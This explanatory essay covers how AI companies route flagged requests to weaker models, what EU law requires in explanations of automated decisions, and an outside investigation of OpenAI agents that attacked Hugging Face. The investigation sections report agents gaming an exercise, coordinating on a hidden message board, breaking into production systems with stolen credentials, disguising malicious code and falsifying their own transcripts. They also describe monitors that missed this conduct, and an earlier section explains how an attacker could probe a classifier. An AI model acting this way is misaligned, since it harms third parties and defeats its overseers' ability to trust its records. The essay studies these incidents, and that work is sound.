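### When a different model answers

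AI companies also change what a user gets by switching to a different model. Requests are checked by a safety classifier, a small model that looks for dangerous or sensitive content. If it flags a request, a weaker or more cautious model answers it.

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers complained that the service was switching models without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a system that moved individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users received no notification. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they also could not turn the routing off, and Turley offered no way to contest a switch. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression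 in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user later quoted a note from the company that appears under some replies. It reads "Used GPT-5" and adds that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care. The note discloses the switch and gives a general reason, but does not specify what was sensitive about the message.

OpenAI did something similar in Codex when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) said that automated monitors would look for suspicious cyber activity and that security professionals might notice the effects, but it did not mention another model. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for developers, explained that the monitors would send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. At that stage, only a test version of Codex's command-line program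 displayed a notice, with other versions due to follow within days. Other users had to look up the model's name in the request logs. One user in a Hacker News thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, apparently discovered the switch this way on 12 February, despite having already verified their identity with OpenAI. Users could report a mistake with a feedback command or regain the stronger model by joining the Trusted Access programme, which required identity verification.

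OpenAI changed the procedure for GPT-5.6. According to an OpenAI help page, Codex now displays a message while an extra safety check runs and offers a retry on a faster, weaker model, which the user can decline. The company promises that Codex "will not silently switch models" through this control. The message, "This request requires additional safety checks", can be misleading. OpenAI states that many risky requests in a short time can lead to checks on every later request from the account, whatever its subject. A user who sees the message on a harmless question about spreadsheets would look for the fault in that question, even though her requests from days before caused the check.

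Anthropic went further than a hidden switch when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. For suspected hacking, dangerous biology or attempts to copy the model, Fable would visibly pass the request to another model. For requests to help build advanced language models, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the model's safety documentation, quoted in Willison (2026). In the quoted passage, Fable still answers these requests, but Anthropic limits how useful the answer is by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal computation. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes a silent downgrade to a less capable model. Codex users could discover a switch from the logs, but Fable users could not have detected these limits by checking the model's name, which would still have been correct.

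AI researchers objected, and the next day Anthropic promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, an older model, and that developers using its API would receive a reason every time. A spokesperson apologised and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June Anthropic noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) that a previous version had described the company's initial safeguards.

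Anthropic describes its current arrangements in two help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Claude reruns a flagged request on a less capable Opus model, tells the user that the model switched, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. When Opus 5.5 is in use, suspected hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, while risky biology and some work on building language models go to Opus 5. Users can turn switching off, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. This lets them choose a visible stop over an altered answer, an option ChatGPT subscribers did not have in 2025.

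Anthropic gives developers who use its API a category identifying the classifier that blocked the request. In its help pages, it promises app users only a notice that the model switched. The classifiers also read files, web results and connected accounts, so a page the agent opened can trigger the switch. In that case, Anthropic's advice to edit the message and try again may not help, and the user isn't told which passage was responsible. Users can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve the classifiers, but the company doesn't promise to review individual cases. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on some models, though not on Opus 5.5.

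### What a precise reason gives away

Companies have a security argument for vague notices. Suppose an attacker sends Fable 5 a request with twenty details, one of which triggers the classifier. If the notice identifies that detail, he rewords it and tries again. If the notice confirms only that the classifier flagged something, he can find the detail in about five attempts by repeatedly removing half of the remaining candidates and checking whether the flag persists. If the company changes the answer in secret, he has to guess from its quality whether each attempt worked, and he may abandon a method that was close to succeeding. Real classifiers respond to combinations and context, so his search would take longer, but a more detailed notice would still shorten it.

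Anthropic evidently expects this kind of probing. To "disrupt coordinated attacks" on its safeguards, it charges for requests that its biology, copying and model-building classifiers refuse before Claude has written anything. Honest users are also charged when a classifier is wrong, but they know their request was refused.

Someone the classifier wrongly flags cannot contest a decision she does not know about or understand. There will be many such people, because Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier it added in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the first ones, flags ordinary coding and debugging even more often.

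In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described receiving a vague automated warning for "Cyber Abuse" about a day after using Codex to help build a tool for exporting account records from their own company's software. The developer appealed and explained the project, but lost. The response did not identify the prompt that had caused the warning or the part of the policy it had broken. The developer asked OpenAI to provide those two facts and a brief description of the behaviour, and someone replied that they would pass the suggestion on. In a similar thread, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, someone pointed the user to the appeal form and cautioned that detailed information about the detection might not be available. These are the users' own accounts, and OpenAI may have had grounds that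 they leave out.

Even so, the developer was asking for very little that an attacker could use. The prompt was the developer's own, the policy is public, and Codex already shows which requests get an extra check. Naming the phrase that triggered the classifier, or the classifier's threshold, would reveal much more, but nobody in the thread asked for that.

Secrecy also affects attackers less than other users. Someone trying to misuse Codex would check the model's name in the logs, as the Hacker News user did, while most customers never open them. The hidden weakening that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 would have been harder to detect, but a researcher whom the classifier had flagged by mistake would have received worse code or advice with no reason to doubt it. She would have lost the chance to appeal, and the errors would have ended up in her own work.

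Verified access lets a company relax its restrictions for some users without telling everyone how the classifier works, but users have to give up some privacy to get it. OpenAI asks individuals who want it for cyber work to prove who they are. An appeal need not require giving up as much privacy. OpenAI asks people whose legitimate requests it keeps blocking to send the exact message they saw, the time, the request's identification number if they have it, and a short, redacted description of the task. It tells them to leave out proprietary and other sensitive data, so they can contest the decision without sending the conversation.

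## What European law makes a decider explain

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what their notices would contain, and Anthropic changed its choice within a day when researchers complained. A company has less freedom in the European Union when software alone makes an important decision about a person, such as whether she gets a loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, then entitles her to learn how the software reached its decision. Two newer laws add duties for AI systems in sensitive fields and for online platforms. Their drafters were not thinking of an agent whose email another program blocks, so lawyers have to work out from the wording whether the laws cover this case.

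### A phone contract at ten euros a month

The leading case on the GDPR duty is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by another company, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that she was not creditworthy.

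CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating. The company challenged the order. It had already sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret protected the rest. In October 2019 a federal court found that CK could not understand from this how the company had calculated her score. The company sent her nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK took the city to court.

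The Vienna court that heard CK's claim saw signs that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was worse than vague and described a result nobody had used. The information the company sent her showed very good credit, but her actual rating had led to a refusal over a payment of €10 a month.

The court asked an expert what CK would need in order to understand the rating. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that went into the rating, such as her date of birth, sex and address
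- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value, for example an age band

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of other people's scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure the GDPR requires.

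### What the explanation has to contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask an organisation whether it has made an automated decision about her and, if it has, request "meaningful information about the logic involved". From 2017, legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the dispute and gives the main objection, which is that the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory remark to the law. Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required an explanation in practice.

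The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of the result it produced for them. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision under Article 22 without knowing the reasons for it. Article 22 covers decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

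The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, briefly and plainly enough for her to understand which of her data the software used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must meet this duty even if its system is complicated. The Court did not forbid companies to disclose their formulas, but a company that does so must still provide an explanation.

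For credit ratings, the Court suggested that a national court could instead accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. In an invented version of CK's case, the company passes anyone who scores at least 500 points, and CK scores 470. A useful notice would read: "You would have passed if you had lived at your present address for three years instead of one. A different age would not have changed the result." CK would then know, without seeing the formula, that her address history counted against her, and she could prove the error if the company had the wrong moving date.

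An authority can also check this kind of explanation relatively easily, by changing the one item and running the calculation again. But many changes might have reversed the same refusal, and the company chooses which to mention. It could truthfully tell CK that a different moving date would have reversed the refusal and leave out that a man with the same record would have passed. A court that accepts this kind of explanation would therefore need to ask about each item of data the software used.

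Because the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", the law requires its explanation to be faithful. The Court also said that if the rating sent to the phone operator differed from the one sent to CK, the company has to explain the one the operator received. But the Court didn't give CK everything she would need to check the explanation. She can see and correct the data the company holds about her, but she has no automatic right to the other people's scores that the expert wanted for comparison.

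*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, warns that technical difficulties, communication problems and trade secrecy can reduce an explanation to the minimum that the law demands and the technology permits. The "equal weighting" notice fits that description. The ruling makes such a notice harder to defend, but national courts still have to decide how much detail is enough in each case.

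### When the explanation would expose a secret or another person

The Vienna court had also asked what happens when the explanation contains a trade secret or somebody else's personal data. Austrian law had a simple answer, which was that the person normally had no right of access if it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected that rule, because it fixes in advance the outcome of a balance that somebody has to strike case by case. In its place the Court set out a procedure:

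1. The company identifies the information that it believes it cannot show the person.
2. It gives that information to the competent data protection authority or court.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in understanding and contesting the decision against the interests of the company or of the other people.
4. It decides how much the person may see, which can be all or part of the material.

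The GDPR's recitals add that the outcome should not be a refusal to give her any information at all.

In the invented case of Anna, her assistant was blocked from emailing her biopsy report to a surgeon. Suppose the law did cover the block, and Anna suspected that the surgeon's address was false. The evidence would be her sister's message, which also contained the sister's medical history. Under the procedure, the operator would give the message to the authority, which could tell Anna that the address appeared in it, or show her only that line, without disclosing the medical history.

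The authority's staff still read the sister's message, so the procedure reduces disclosure but doesn't eliminate it. The GDPR binds them to secrecy during and after their employment. The authority may order a company to hand over anything it needs for its work, and the company must by law comply. Cryptographic proofs might one day let the authority check some decisions without reading the inputs.

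The procedure can be unfair to the person. She can't comment on material she hasn't seen, and an official who reads only the company's account may miss an error that she would spot at once. The Vienna court asked which rights she keeps in that situation, but the Court of Justice answered only that the authority or court must weigh the competing interests. EU law on trade secrets is more specific. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a judge may restrict who sees the documents but must allow access to at least one person from each side and their lawyers. That rule does not govern claims like CK's, though a national court could borrow the idea.

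The ruling also deals only with trade secrets and personal data. It doesn't discuss companies that withhold details to make attacks harder, as AI companies do with their safety classifiers. Such a company could argue that its classifier's threshold is a trade secret. But information counts as a trade secret under EU law only if it has commercial value because it is secret, and a threshold kept secret for security may not meet that condition.

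The 2019 judgment in CK's favour was final and enforceable, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what it required.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK brought her claim against the company that produced the rating, although the phone operator had refused her the contract. Under a newer right, the organisation that took the decision must explain it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases on the system's output. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They may then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements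 of the decision.

The article applies only to high-risk systems in most of the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the justice system and access to essential services. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. A case like CK's could therefore come under both laws, and she could ask the rating company about the logic behind its rating and the phone operator about the part the rating played in its decision.

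Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions that software makes alone, while Article 86 requires only that the organisation based its decision on the system's output. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) calls Article 86 the only right that the AI Act gives to affected people.

It is harder to establish when the right begins. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, lists no exception for Chapter IX. On the timetable's wording,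 then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion that Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium) published before the change, also gave that date for most of the remaining provisions, subject to the amendments then under discussion.

Other parts of the law point to a later date. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to the organisations that use it only if its design later changes significantly. On this reading, a bank that keeps using one of today's systems without significant design changes would owe no explanation under Article 86 even after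 that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and those who supply or use them must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amending law does not mention this conflict, and a court may have to resolve it. Guidance on which systems count as high-risk is also unfinished. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and has until August 2027 to publish the final version. A person refused credit this autumn would have a stronger case under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

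### Billions of reasons without the posts

Courts and authorities examine GDPR explanations one complaint at a time. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, instead requires a reason for every decision of a certain kind. When a hosting service removes a user's post, shows it to fewer people, stops payments for it or suspends the account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, Article 17 obliges it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must contain:

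- the restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts the service relied on, including whether it acted on a complaint or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means
- the law or the contract term that the content broke, with an explanation of why
- how the user can challenge the decision

The Digital Services Act's duty to explain covers a post that stays online but is shown to fewer readers. In that respect the law is stricter than the standard the AI companies set themselves when they switched models without telling the user.

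Online platforms must also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database. Each entry has fixed fields for the type of restriction, the legal ground, the category of violation, and whether software detected the content and made the decision. It does not include the post. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the previous 180 days. Software made 43% of the decisions without human involvement.

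The category that platforms chose most often was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". In the terms used for Anna's blocked email, this is a reason code that gives almost no information. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) summarises earlier work in which platforms mostly reported a breach of their terms without saying which provision was breached. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites a study in which platforms formally complied but left out many optional details that would have been informative.

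*Record Sufficiency* (2026) used a language model to code 25 real entries, one from each of 25 platforms, and the author reviewed the coding. An optional field lets a platform state that a post broke its terms but was not illegal, which matters to the person who wrote the post. Only five entries included this statement.

Platforms may not be wholly to blame. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with the platforms' own terms and found that the two seem to cover partly different subjects. The definition of the "other" category also overlaps with more specific ones, so a platform reporting honestly may be able to defend several choices. The comparison relied partly on an automated classifier that agreed only modestly with a human reader. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also partly blames the reporting tools, because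 they let a platform comply formally while giving minimal or vague details.

More seriously, some entries are probably wrong. The Commission introduced common templates for the platforms' own periodic reports in July 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first of these reports with 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025. The table gives both sources' counts of the actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The two counts should in principle be the same.

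| Platform | Statements in the public database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

X submits statements only about illegal content. It describes the content as synthetic media in almost all of them, and in practically all it claims that a person handled the content, without automated help, on the day it was posted. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. The DSA requires platforms to submit statements without undue delay, but half of X's arrived more than 30 days after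 the decision, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days.

The researchers found these errors without seeing any posts, using only dates, categories and totals, which identify nobody. An operator of AI agents could publish similar records of its blocked actions, and outsiders could check them for impossible patterns. But outsiders could not tell whether any one reason was right. A joke about a football club may be recorded as "hate speech" in a statement whose other fields are all consistent with that label.

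Researchers have tried to fill the gap with language models that match a database entry to the clause of the platform's terms it most probably refers to. The match can help a reader understand the entry, but it is a guess by a model that did not take part in the decision, so it does not make the platform's reason more faithful.

These studies examined the public copies, and *Record Sufficiency* did not examine the statements users received. A user's own statement may be better, and she can compare it with her post. Many users contest decisions successfully. Creatives Unite's *DSA* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, though at the present rate they issue that many statements in less than three days. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, out-of-court dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms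 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. Because people choose which cases to take that far, this figure can't be applied to all decisions. Still, it suggests that a person who knows roughly what she did and which rule the platform applied often has enough to win.

### Whether a blocked action is a decision about a person

Software stopping an agent does not by itself trigger any of these duties. The GDPR's right to an explanation arises when an automated decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. If a reviewer model stops a programmer's agent from overwriting a project's shared history, she loses some time but can approve the command herself, so it would be hard to call that a decision about her. Anna has a stronger case because the block concerns her medical care, but she set the rule and could approve the email in a moment. If a hospital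 had set the rule and she could not override it before her operation, she would have a much better argument that the right applies.

The GDPR applies more clearly when an agent's blocked action would have benefited a customer. Suppose a phone operator uses an agent to sign up customers. The agent prepares a contract for Maria, but a reviewer model blocks it under a rule about payment risk. No employee looks at the case, and Maria ends up without a contract, as CK did.

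An earlier ruling makes it a weak defence for the operator to say that the reviewer only gave an opinion on one message. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person, according to a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. An agent that cannot send a contract without the reviewer's approval depends on the reviewer's verdict at least as heavily. But the Court has not applied this reasoning to a reviewer model, and the operator could argue that a delayed message is not a refusal.

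If the right does apply, Maria could ask which of her data counted against her and what would have changed the result. A log that held only the rule's name would not contain those answers. A written rationale might, but the operator would have to show that it described what the software actually applied. A credit agency can recalculate a score from its formula. A language model may give a different answer when an irrelevant word changes, or even when the input stays the same, so rerunning a reviewer model once with different data would be weaker evidence than recalculating a formula.

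Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies depends on what the system is for. A coding assistant is not high-risk merely because it is an agent. Under the amending law, testing bodies can apply to assess high-risk systems that use "Agentic AI", so lawmakers expected some agents to be high-risk. An agent that judged Maria's creditworthiness would probably be high-risk. If the reviewer blocked the contract and nobody at the company noticed, it is less clear whether the operator "took" a decision based on the system's output.

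The same uncertainty affects employees. A log entry that shows "Data Exfiltration" beside a worker's email address is not in itself a decision about her. If her employer dismisses her largely because of it, she could rely on the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the reviewer's verdict was the real decision. Annex III also covers employment, but a security tool would not obviously become an employment system because a manager once used its log against somebody.

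The DSA applies once an agent's work reaches a platform. If a social network removes a post that an agent published from Tom's account, it must give Tom a statement of reasons, just as if he had written the post himself. If his own privacy software blocks the post first, no platform has restricted anything, so nobody has to give him a statement. It is less clear whether a company that provides an AI assistant is itself a hosting service because it stores the conversations and files that its users upload. If it is, it would have to tell a user whose account it suspends for breaking its terms which term it relied on, and explain the decision. The developer who lost an appeal against OpenAI's "Cyber Abuse" warning had asked for little more than that, but a warning alone may not count as a restriction.

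Article 15 of the GDPR also lets a person ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, even if it has made no automated decision and none of these thresholds is met. An employee could use this right to obtain the log entries about her agent's denials, although the employer would have to protect other people whose details appear in them. She could not obtain a reason that the software never stored.

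## Outside investigators reading the logs of the Hugging Face attack

The three researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 read the logs because OpenAI invited them, on terms they had agreed with the company. Unlike a data protection authority under European law, they had no power to demand the company's records.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each agent to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved by the permitted route. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that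 hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked. They reached its production systems and copied private data before Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators described their procedure in unusual detail, including what went wrong.

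### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises. It invited the investigators back twice, and they worked there for six days in all between late July and 16 August. The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main things they did, and in what order?
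4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together?
7. Did the exercise itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions in a proposal on how outsiders could investigate incidents like this, which METR published on 28 July, the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three topics in the proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how the agents' training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

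The investigators took no fee, in line with METR's policy, but OpenAI let them use its models for free, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). At first, OpenAI's safety classifiers interfered with the work, presumably because the logs of a hacking campaign resemble hacking. OpenAI then gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, without those classifiers.

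By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and its raw chain of thought, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data.

The investigators also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what an agent wrote before it joined the attack, but they could not rerun the agent with one fact changed to see whether it would still have joined. Their account of the agents' motives therefore relies heavily on the reasons the agents wrote down, which may not be the real ones.

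### What readers of the report could not see

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would show readers roughly what was missing. For example, the agent that coordinated much of the cheating appears as "PHASEONE[big]". The agent had chosen the second half of its name, and the original wording apparently revealed how much computing budget OpenAI had given it.

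OpenAI separately limited how much raw chain of thought the investigators could publish. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one passage because any paraphrase would have implied a more precise understanding than they had.

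A paraphrase usually conveys the gist, but a dispute can depend on a single word. One agent considered writing some code differently because that would be "less suspicious". The model that analysed this transcript argued that the agent was worried about a program that rejects malicious-looking web addresses, and that no human was involved. The published sentence is a paraphrase, so readers can't see the agent's exact words or the text around them to judge which reading is right.

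The report opens with a redaction summary statement to help readers judge how much the missing material matters. The investigators, who had seen everything OpenAI removed, state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers who trust the investigators can therefore conclude that the gaps are minor without learning what was in them, but the statement is of little use to anyone else. For instance, the investigators estimate that 3 to 4% of the agents' activity was lost when their working environments reset, but OpenAI redacted part of the method, so nobody outside can repeat the calculation.

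METR's statements about redactions vary, even for the same company. When it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2025) found that the redactions were "justified on balance" and that the public version marked them accurately. Its statement on a study it published in November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, was much less reassuring. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. A German version of the full statement, reposted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. METR also supplied a table showing which key evidence it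 could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. METR still published an unfavourable statement about Anthropic, which makes its favourable one about OpenAI more believable.

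### Who chose the transcripts

Transcripts that OpenAI had not given the investigators were a harder problem than redactions, which are visible to the reader. Nothing in the transcripts they had showed what was missing.

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the set was. They proposed a broader set but were willing to go ahead with the existing one if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer.

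On the second visit the investigators tested the set of logs that OpenAI had assembled specifically to capture the attack. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tested about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and found the agents behind a quarter of them. The set contained a minority of the attack activity.

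OpenAI then assembled another set by taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This rule was much simpler, and similar to one the investigators had proposed. It produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | Result of the tracing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, later about 285 | search for signs of the break-in | not yet tested |
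| 5–6 August | about 285 | the same | authors found for 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | search for the message board's address | exact action found for 93 of 100 messages |

For the final test, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and had a model search the transcripts for the point where an agent had posted each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six others it found the agent but not the action, in most cases because the transcript broke off early or a reset had erased part of it. It could not find the author of the last message. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, which is still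 far above the earlier figure of a quarter.

The test can't detect an agent that joined the attack without using the board, and OpenAI's search rule would have missed it too. The investigators found agents exchanging files through other services, but judged that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place there.

The fuller set of transcripts changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They also learned that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

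This could have happened without bad faith on OpenAI's part. A search for signs of a break-in tends to find the agents that broke in and to miss some of those that organised the work. But a company that wanted to mislead a reviewer could choose its logs in the same way, and someone who read only those logs could not tell the two cases apart. The investigators could tell because they had a second record, the full message board, to compare with the transcripts. OpenAI had supplied that too, but to hide an agent it would have had to alter both records so that they still matched.

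Someone reviewing an employer's blocked actions or a platform's moderation could ask for something similar. She would need a complete list, such as the ID of every session or every denial, so that she could draw her own random sample. She would also need the exact rule the company used to search its logs. Neither would require her to read much private text.

### Models as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading at a normal pace would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. If all 1,300 transcripts were only that long, reading them would take more than 30 working years.

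The investigators therefore used LLM judges, which are language models that read logs after the event and report what they find. Most were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further copies. The investigators defined twelve kinds of behaviour to look for, such as deceiving people or helping another agent for no clear benefit. For each kind, a model went through every section of every transcript, listed the most relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for some of the twelve searches the investigators had no time to read or use much of the output.

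They call these models "often-unreliable" and give examples:

- A model preparing a chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another model reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
- The first search for deception missed the falsified entries altogether. A later search aimed at tampering found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it, but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.
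- A model that sorted messages by topic could not reliably separate plans to trick the scorer from plans to alter logs, so the investigators merged the two categories.
- Strict criteria produced an estimate that at least 20% of agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts. Earlier, looser criteria, which also counted some other forms of cheating, had produced about 50%.

Other mistakes affected the explanations directly. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's summary of this episode did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that this might make their report too charitable to the agents. They had a second model review the episode,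 and its review stated that the first model may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

Anthropic (2026) found the same weakness when it assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It tried new monitoring that reads a model's chain of thought after the event. This would have missed the worst incident, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

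That result supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from the reviewer in auto mode. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents it tested. An investigator wants to know why the agent acted, so she can't discard its reasoning. But she could have one model judge the actions alone and another judge them together with the reasoning, and then herself read the passages where the models disagree.

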